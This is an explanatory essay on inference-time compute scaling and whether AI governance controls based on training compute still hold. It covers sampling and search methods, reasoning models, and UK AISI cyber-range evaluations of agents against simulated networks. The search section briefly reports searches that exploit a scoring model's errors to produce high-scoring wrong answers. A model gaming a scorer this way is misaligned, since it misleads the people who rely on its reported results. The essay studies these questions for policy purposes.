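# Inference-time compute scaling and controls that apply only to training

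## Training, inference and why controls were drawn around training

Inference-time compute scaling means getting better results from a finished AI model by using more computation each time it runs. It drew wide attention in September 2024, when the US company OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The practice matters for AI policy because many proposals to limit the most capable ("frontier") systems restrict only the computation used to train a model. These proposals don't restrict running a model, called inference, partly so that ordinary businesses and their customers can carry on as before. If a developer can get frontier results by running a smaller model for longer, such a rule may fail to cover some of what its drafters meant to limit. Extending the rule to inference might close the gap, but it would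 also burden people who use models for ordinary tasks such as translating a document.

### How a model is made and run

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A computer produces each new token through a series of multiplications and additions that use the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

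Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Post-training adjusts the same weights using a smaller, more selective set of material. Developers can train the model on worked examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the software reinforces whatever led to answers that people or automatic checkers scored well. Reasoning models learn to write their long chains of steps at this stage. After post-training, the weights stay fixed, and every use of the model is inference.

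This work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute is the total number of operations performed, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has covered and the rate to the car's speed. AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, from the US company Nvidia, which performs 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

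Two rules of thumb, standard among engineers, give the cost of each activity:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training takes three times as much computation per token because the software must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, which adds about four operations per weight. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those the formulas include only the weights used.

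Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single A100 at full speed would need about 900 years, and 3,700 of them would need three months. Real runs reach only a fraction of full speed, so a developer would need two or three times as many chips.

The finished model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the developer could serve 45 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, and inference matches pre-training after 450 million answers.

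This is why the compute spent on one answer needs to be treated separately from the compute spent on inference as a whole. An inference cluster (a group of chips that runs models) with 1,000 A100s at full speed could in theory write about 1.5 million tokens per second with the model above, though real systems are slower because they have to move the weights in and out of memory. The operator could use those tokens for about 1,500 short answers per second or 15 very long ones, with the same chips and electricity. Inference scaling concerns the second use, where each task gets more compute.

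Inference already used more resources than training before reasoning models appeared. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's estimate that inference took 60% of the energy its machine-learning work used from 2019 to 2021, and estimates of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. These figures predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to present shares, but they show that much everyday computing, including web search and voice recognition, was inference long before anyone worried about it as a route to frontier capability.

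Training compute here means the total number of operations used to produce a model, including post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute used and, in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, 14%. That was a sensible simplification in 2024, but it no longer is. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that the US company xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training it.

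### What a control can act on

A training-only control is a rule or agreement that restricts training or attaches duties to it, but does not limit inference. It usually applies above a set amount of training compute, called a training-compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both attach duties to large training runs without forbidding them. Some proposals would prohibit training above a higher threshold, with few exceptions.

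Governments can also control chips, weights or uses. Export rules on chips restrict who may buy the hardware. A country without advanced chips has trouble running large models as well as training them, so these rules affect inference to some degree, whatever their purpose. Controls on weights include security requirements against theft and limits on publication. Controls on uses apply to an application regardless of how much compute is behind it, as with the AI Act's requirements for systems used in hiring and education.

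Some measures fall into more than one of these categories. Sastry and colleagues describe a technical limit that would let a chip exchange data at full speed with a fixed number of approved partners and only slowly with any other chip. The limit applies to hardware but is meant to restrict training, because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips in constant communication. Owners could still use the restricted chips for smaller jobs. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and leave open what the speed limit should be.

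### The case for controlling training

The case for controlling training starts from scaling laws, the observed relationships in which a given model design's error on held-out text falls smoothly as training compute, data and parameters grow together. Developers acted on these laws by using more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months, while the compute a dollar could buy doubled only about every two years. The rest of the growth came from spending more money on more chips.

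Lower error tends to bring more capability, though unevenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because it correlates only loosely with error, as does error with capability and capability with risk. They want regulators to use a compute threshold as a first filter to select models for testing, and then to base the required safeguards on the test results.

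Regulators accept training compute as a crude proxy mostly because they can have the number early. A developer planning a run knows how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens it will train on, and can use the formula above to estimate compute before training starts. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers chose this measure mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance. Early notice also lets a developer put strong security in place during training, before there are finished weights to steal.

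Training compute is also hard to fake without giving something up. A company can deliberately tune a model to do badly on a test, but if it cuts training compute while using the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Cloud companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without looking at the customer's data or code. Better algorithms weaken the link between training compute and capability over time, since they get more capability from each operation. Heim and Koessler treat this as gradual progress that regulators can track by adjusting the threshold.

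Large computing clusters are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100. The cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and such a facility needs permits and a power connection. The chips come through a narrow supply chain, in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy once they are public.

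The cost of training keeps the number of regulated parties small. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10²⁶ run $70 million, using a rental price for H100s that they call optimistic and excluding staff and preliminary experiments. Few organisations spend that much on one model, so a high threshold does not affect start-ups and universities. The number of regulated parties still depends on where the threshold is set. Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP by 2017, but more than 200 had done so when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* went to press.

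Running a model is closer to where harm occurs than training it, and regulators in most industries look at the product and its use. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the deployment of AI too, but they give two reasons why such rules would be inadequate alone. First, no regulator could be confident of finding every copy of a model, because a copy needs comparatively little hardware, perhaps a few dozen chips, and a developer may publish the weights or a thief may take them. Second, even limited use can cause widespread harm. A single small deployment that designed a new pathogen could do damage everywhere once the design spread, and a model used only inside its developer's offices can cause harm before any customer sees it. Controls were drawn around training because it was the last stage at which a dangerous model was still one large, visible project.

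The economic argument for sparing inference is less explicit in these papers, but it recurs throughout them. Sastry and colleagues write that regulating every instance of deployment would be neither feasible nor desirable, and one of their safeguards is to exclude small-scale computing from control. They also warn that a crude annual quota on chip production would raise the price of compute for everyone, hurting most those who already struggle to afford it. A rule on very large training runs does not directly raise the price of compute for a firm that uses a finished model to answer customers' questions.

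The case for controlling only training is stronger when the purpose is to deny compute to particular states. Export controls apply to whole countries and organisations because governments cannot reliably see what a chip does after the sale. They therefore also restrict scientific research and other harmless work. Sastry and colleagues add that broad denial raises geopolitical tension and gives the excluded country a stronger motive to build its own chip industry. Controls confined to large training runs look much milder. A state under them could still run translation services and hospital diagnostic software, and its government would have less reason to treat the controls as an attack on its economy. That is a considerable diplomatic advantage, provided the line between training and inference separates dangerous capability from ordinary use.

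The early advocates knew that drawing the line at training was imperfect. Sastry and colleagues mention that generating many outputs from a smaller model and choosing among them can match fewer outputs from a larger one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that developers could move some of their spending from training to inference. It also explains that regulators might still leave inference out of the measure because developers rarely publish the relevant data and researchers knew less about how inference compute relates to capability.

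Heim and Koessler addressed the problem under the term "post-training enhancements", which covers improvements to a model after pre-training. They accepted estimates that such techniques could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested that regulators might set thresholds about a factor of ten lower as a buffer. Much of the original case for controls on training rests on their expectation that enhancements would not let a model "skip multiple generations" and equal one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

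### The challenge in five premises

Ord's paper is one of several places where critics have questioned whether the training line still holds. Their argument is easier to assess in separate steps:

1. Results improve when a model spends more compute on each answer.
2. The gain can carry a model that the control permits past the level of capability the control was supposed to hold.
3. Running existing models helps developers to build better ones, because the models produce training data and do research work.
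4. The controls leave inference free.
5. Governments cannot limit inference without burdening ordinary use.

Premises 1 and 2 together can support the claim that large inference clusters are a source of frontier capability. Premise 1 alone is not enough, because a model might improve with every extra token and still level off far below the frontier. Premise 2 depends on how far the gain goes, on which tasks and at what price. An actor who needs one excellent answer can afford a much larger inference budget (the tokens, money or time allowed for a task) than a company serving millions of people.

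Premise 3 supports the same claim separately and could be true even if premise 2 were false, because a model can write useful training data or debug a colleague's code without itself passing any limit. But the better model still has to be trained, and a cap on training compute applies to that run too. Inference weakens the cap only if the data or research it yields lets developers get more capability from the training compute they are allowed. An explanatory passage in the AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's training total, so the threshold covers some of this inference.

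To conclude that the capability goes uncontrolled, a critic must add premise 4, which is about particular rules and so may be true in one country and false in another. What "control" means also depends on the rule. If a threshold only triggers duties, a capable model would escape examination. If a treaty forbids training above a line, the failure would be worse, because the capability that the parties agreed to prevent would exist anyway. For a model above the threshold, the developer already has duties, and the remaining question is whether the required tests use as much inference as the model's eventual users will.

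Premise 5 concerns the burden of closing a gap, not whether one exists. If it is false, premises 1 to 4 support amending the rules, and nobody has to give up much. If it is true, governments must choose between leaving some frontier capability outside their controls and burdening people who pose no danger. If premises 2 and 3 are weak, even a modest burden on ordinary users may be hard to justify. The size of the burden depends on the rule, and a reporting duty for the owners of very large clusters is far lighter than a ration on everyone's tokens.

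Describing clusters as a "source" of capability is shorthand. A cluster provides no capability until its operator loads a model's weights, and what the operator can then do depends on the quality of those weights and on how much compute each task receives. Two states with identical inference clusters may therefore have very different capabilities. Operators may train a model themselves, download published weights, or steal them. Controls on weights can therefore limit what an operator does with a cluster that training rules don't cover, unless comparable weights are free to download. A customer who buys answers from a developer over the internet needs no cluster, but the developer can monitor the account and close it.

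## How compute spent at answer time improves results

An operator who has a model's weights can spend more compute on a task by letting the model write for longer before it answers, or by running it many times and keeping the best result. Most methods combine the two. How much the extra compute improves results depends heavily on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Repeated attempts

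At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers, and a model that usually fails at a task may occasionally solve it.

Suppose the model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

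1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 2% of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Reaching a 50% chance takes 35 attempts, and reaching 99% takes 228. If p is 0.01%, 100 attempts give a 1% chance and 10,000 give 63%, and if p is zero, more attempts don't help.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so putting an average into it can mislead. A model that solves 2% of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on the first attempt would solve about 87% of the tasks with 100 attempts at each if it had a 2% chance on every task, but still only 2% if it always solved the same 2% of tasks and had no chance on the rest.

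Real models fall in between, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They ran models up to 10,000 times on each maths or programming problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects, they stopped at 250 attempts because each one involved a long exchange with software tools. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so its chance on many of the bugs must have been close to zero.

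Small models showed some of the sharpest increases. Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. But repeated attempts don't help if a model lacks the ability entirely. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the same problems however many attempts they made, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attributed to a lack of code in the training data.

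Across most models and tasks, the coverage curve followed a regular pattern:

log(coverage) ≈ a × k^b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Over several orders of magnitude, the curve often looks close to a straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis. One explanation is that the tasks in a benchmark differ widely in difficulty, so each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another batch of them. Brown and colleagues call the fit less exact than the scaling laws for training, and one of their curves clearly deviates from it.

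### Finding the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled answer is correct, but a user needs to know which one is correct. Programmers can run tests on code, and mathematicians can run formal proofs through a proof checker, so higher coverage directly improves results in those fields.

Most questions have no such checker. On a set of competition maths problems, coverage for Meta's small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also had software choose one final answer per problem without access to the solutions. With a hundred times as much compute, the selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to only 41.4% correct, because it often failed to select a correct answer when the attempts included one.

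In majority voting, the software picks the most common final answer from many attempts. If the right answer comes up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 30%, a large enough vote will almost always be correct. It will almost always be wrong if the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and a single wrong answer in 40%. The result usually stops changing after about a hundred attempts.

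The other common method uses a scoring model, a second model trained to rate answers. Its errors do more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose a scoring model accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are right, about two thirds of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, about one in eleven accepted answers is right, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. Even software tests are imperfect checkers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems could give different verdicts on the same code.

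### Search and revision

A scoring model can also guide a solution while the main model is still writing it. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one to estimate, after each step of a solution, how likely the solution was to end correctly. They tested it with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 high-school competition maths problems, and compared several ways of using the scores:

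- In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and the software picks the answer with the highest total score.
- In beam search, the model writes N versions of the first step. The software keeps the highest-scoring ones, the model writes several continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.
- Lookahead search works like beam search, but the model also writes a few steps ahead of each candidate before the software scores it, which costs more.

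With a small compute budget, beam search did much better than best-of-N. As the budget rose towards 256 solutions, this advantage shrank and often reversed. Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget. Stronger searches exploit the scoring model's mistakes more thoroughly, and at larger budgets the search began to find solutions that scored well but were wrong, including some that ended in repetitive filler and others only a step or two long.

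Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. More beam search made results worse on the two easiest levels and better on the next two. No method made much progress on the hardest level, which is consistent with the formula for repeated attempts, since p is close to zero there.

Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its own work, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Accuracy rose with successive revisions, even beyond the four in the training examples. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the software still had to choose among the versions. Easy problems did best when all the compute went to revisions, and hard ones when it was split between revisions and fresh attempts. By matching the method to the difficulty,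 they could beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, excluding the compute needed to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise reports that the best strategy depends on the model, the scoring model and the problem.

### Longer chains of thought

Reasoning models do much of this search within a single answer. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard, so it can do very little if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps first gives it more computation and lets later tokens build on earlier ones. The model can also check a result or abandon an approach that has failed.

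Developers teach this in post-training, through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Checking and backtracking become more common if they tend to lead to right answers.

Long chains have drawbacks that repeated attempts avoid. They take more compute than the rule of thumb of 2 × parameters per token suggests, because the rule leaves out the work of processing earlier text, which grows with the length of the chain. They are also slow, because the model has to write its tokens in order. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer chains with majority voting on maths problems, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer chains gave more accuracy per token, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel. An operator with many chips and little time may therefore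 prefer voting, even though it uses more compute.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, charted the model's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each answer. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the training half of the chart must show only the compute for reasoning training, because showing total training compute would have required OpenAI to build many versions of o1 on barely finished pre-training. On that reading, the chart separates the gains from teaching the same pre-trained model to reason and from letting it reason for longer. The chart is OpenAI's own and covers only one model and one exam.

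In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a benchmark the foundation runs. Its visual puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports results at two compute settings on 100 private puzzles. At the lower setting, o3 made 6 attempts per puzzle and used a total of 33.5 million tokens, about 56,000 per attempt. At the higher setting, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle and used 172 times as much compute. o3 scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% at the higher one, according to a statement by ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced.

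BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the foundation first estimated the cost of the higher setting at about $3,000 per puzzle, then raised the estimate to possibly $30,000. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so both figures depend on assumptions about what it would charge.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis costs

Charts of inference scaling nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right is a multiplication. A straight line on such a chart means:

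score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds b points. Gaining another Δ points means multiplying the compute by 10^(Δ/b), so the compute required grows exponentially with the score. This relationship can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

o3's score rose 11.8 points with 172 times as much compute, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. Two measurements aren't enough to establish that this rate is constant, but if it had continued, the next 5 points would have cost up to $300,000 per puzzle.

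Repeatedly doubling the compute is easier to afford if the starting cost is low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the company Irregular on a set of cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive run under the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60, so a run 25 times as long would cost no more than about $1,500 at the same price per token, which someone who needed only one result might consider cheap.

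### Long agent runs

AISI ran these tasks with agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, by software that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. When the record of the run grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Token counts for agents include what the model reads as well as what it writes, so they are not directly comparable with the length of an answer.

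AISI's most demanding tests are simulated computer networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results at budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The number of steps completed was still rising at the 100-million-token limit. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended systems.

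AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished this range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Much of an agent's token budget goes on work such as reading files and running commands, so these gains don't all come from harder thinking. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. The tokens required rose roughly in proportion to the human time, though with a lot of variation. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, whether or not the model is capable of completing them.

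Gains from extra compute look larger when measured by task length. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on its cyber tasks, this length rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times the budget gave about seven times the length, a much larger gain than a logarithmic curve of success rates would suggest. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, was 12 hours. Another model, whose estimates were well within the measured range, went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in budget.

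An operator can also run many agents at once. The formula for repeated attempts applies if each agent attempts the whole task independently, but not if they divide the work and share what they find. A team that shares work might finish a long task sooner, but it uses tokens on coordination and can spread one agent's mistake to the others. AISI's range results come from single runs, so they can't establish how much such a team would add.

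### Which tasks gain and where the curves flatten

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team led by AISI researchers, tested how far the cyber results carry over to other fields. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow, and ran each model on each task ten times. The table shows the average gain from the top of the usual budget range to the highest budget tested. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

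| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
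| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Clinical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little in total because its usual budget was already close to the highest one tested. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens, and all ten models that AISI ran on its short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

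HealthBench is the clear exception, since every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend mostly on knowledge already in the model, or that the grading or their set-up may have hidden further gains. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. SWE-Bench Pro fits this explanation less well, because an agent can run code there too. Most of its gain probably comes at smaller budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

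Results can also stop improving with more compute either because the model is stuck or because it has little left to gain. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off after completing few steps, probably because it couldn't do the later steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the maximum score.

The researchers counted a run as successful if any answer it submitted was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The curves therefore can never fall, and they show the success rate a user could get with a reliable way to check answers. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates were lower on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

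They also measured the value of feedback by showing the model, in half the runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Feedback helped less on the other benchmarks, and on three of them its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A user with a hard question like these has nobody to confirm the answer, so the 9-point gain is more realistic.

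On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same total budget among ten independent runs, instead of using it all on one, raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An attempt at a long task can succeed only after a certain amount of uninterrupted work.

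The evidence for Premise 1 is therefore strong for mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, but weak for questions that depend on knowledge or judgement. Even where the gains are large, agents seem to reach diminishing returns sooner than people do. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, thinks this is true of most tasks today but could change.

### The budget and the training behind it

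A larger compute budget improves results only if the model can use it. In 2024, Snell and colleagues had to train their model specially to revise its answers, because asking existing models to correct themselves mostly failed. As late as 2025, many agents soon lost track of long tasks, so a larger budget mainly added cost. In cyber tasks, AISI dates the change to models released around November 2025, which could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of this came from the models and how much from the software around them.

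Isolating the effect of the inference budget requires keeping the weights fixed, as ARC Prize did with o3. Increasing compute 172-fold added 12 points to the score. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5%. Most of the rise from 5% to 75.7% came with the new model, which had trained on the benchmark's public puzzles and had learned to write long chains of reasoning. Training and inference both contributed to that rise, because the training made the long chains useful. Running GPT-4o for longer could not have produced the same rise unless GPT-4o had been able to make use of the extra time.

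Results also improve when the budget stays fixed and the model changes. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete cyber tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task. The best models of 2026 reach roughly 2 hours with the same budget. That improvement is about as large as the one the best models get from a budget twenty times larger. Further work on a single model can also improve results. AISI reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second range that no model had completed before.

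The gains from newer models and from larger token budgets reinforce each other. McFadyen and colleagues found that, at large budgets, newer models solved more tasks than older ones, especially hard tasks, and solved them more reliably. Newer models did not as consistently use fewer tokens on tasks that older models could already do. In AISI's cyber results, the upward trend across models released over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

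The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use a large inference budget counts toward training compute, so a cap on training could delay models that make better use of inference. The cap would not stop an operator from giving a larger inference budget to a model that has already had this training.

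## How far inference compute can replace training compute

Premise 2 holds only if extra inference can lift a permitted model above the capability level that a control's drafters had in mind. Ord writes that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer could then obey a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and still get results that would otherwise take a thousand times as much training compute. He expects people to do this at first for a few important tasks, and they might even multiply inference compute by 100,000 for these.

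Ord offers this as an illustration, with the caveat that current methods often reach a plateau where more compute no longer improves performance, and that developers need substantial research and engineering to get past it. He adds that they are making progress, since o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Whether his example is realistic depends on how much inference compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute, and on how much training compute can be replaced before the model reaches its plateau.

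### Curves of equal performance

Ord relies on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), published a year before o1 appeared, for the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson gathered results for several techniques and fitted formulas that predict performance from training compute and from inference compute per task. They then worked out which combinations of the two give the same performance.

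The combinations of training and inference compute that give the same performance form a roughly L-shaped curve on a chart with logarithmic axes, where training compute is horizontal and inference compute is vertical. Near the bend, a developer can train a model less and compensate by running it more. Further up the vertical arm, the gains from more inference have plateaued, so it can't replace any more training. Along the horizontal arm, more training no longer reduces the inference needed.

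If performance depended only on training compute multiplied by inference compute, the curve would be a straight diagonal and the exchange would never end. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reads Villalobos and Atkinson this way, so that doubling one kind of compute makes up for halving the other. Their own estimates are less generous to inference and vary with the task:

- For most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more inference can replace about 1 order of training.
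- For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or break down into easier parts, 2 to 3 orders can replace about 2.
- For tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts cost little, 5 to 6 orders can replace 3 or 4. They had seen this only in programming problems and formal mathematics.

The estimates for programming come from AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, extra attempts stopped helping after 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute had replaced 1 order of magnitude of training compute. With unlimited submissions, the fitted curve continued to about 6 orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in that figure because they extended the curve over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of maths problems, results levelled off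 even when every attempt counted.

They also tested agents that play the board game Hex and can vary how many moves ahead they search. At low levels of play, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra search compute. Near perfect play, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search could replace 1.6 of training, but at perfect play, extra search could no longer replace training. Combining two techniques sometimes gave the full benefit of both, but Villalobos and Atkinson thought that techniques would usually interfere with each other. They did not expect any combination of similar methods to replace more than three or four orders of magnitude of training compute.

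### Benchmark data from reasoning models

Three years later, Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) looked for the same trade-off between training and inference compute in current models. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft international agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

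He took benchmark scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. His main charts use four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then drew separate curves for models in different training-compute ranges, with each range spanning half an order of magnitude.

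In every release period examined, average scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. Later models also scored higher than earlier ones with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they kept improving up to larger token counts. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

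Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate between training and inference compute by comparing how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude. The correct figure makes inference a somewhat better substitute for training than he reports.

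Even the corrected figure is rough. It comes from one score on one benchmark, and each range of training compute is half an order of magnitude wide, so models from different groups could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla also warns that the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates with wide margins of error.

A more serious problem is that the points on each curve come from different models. The models that wrote 1.6 million tokens may be newer than those that wrote fewer, with better training methods, so some of the apparent gain from tokens may come from those methods. For the same reason, a plateau in the average may only mean that the models that write the most are not the best ones, and each of them might still improve with a larger budget.

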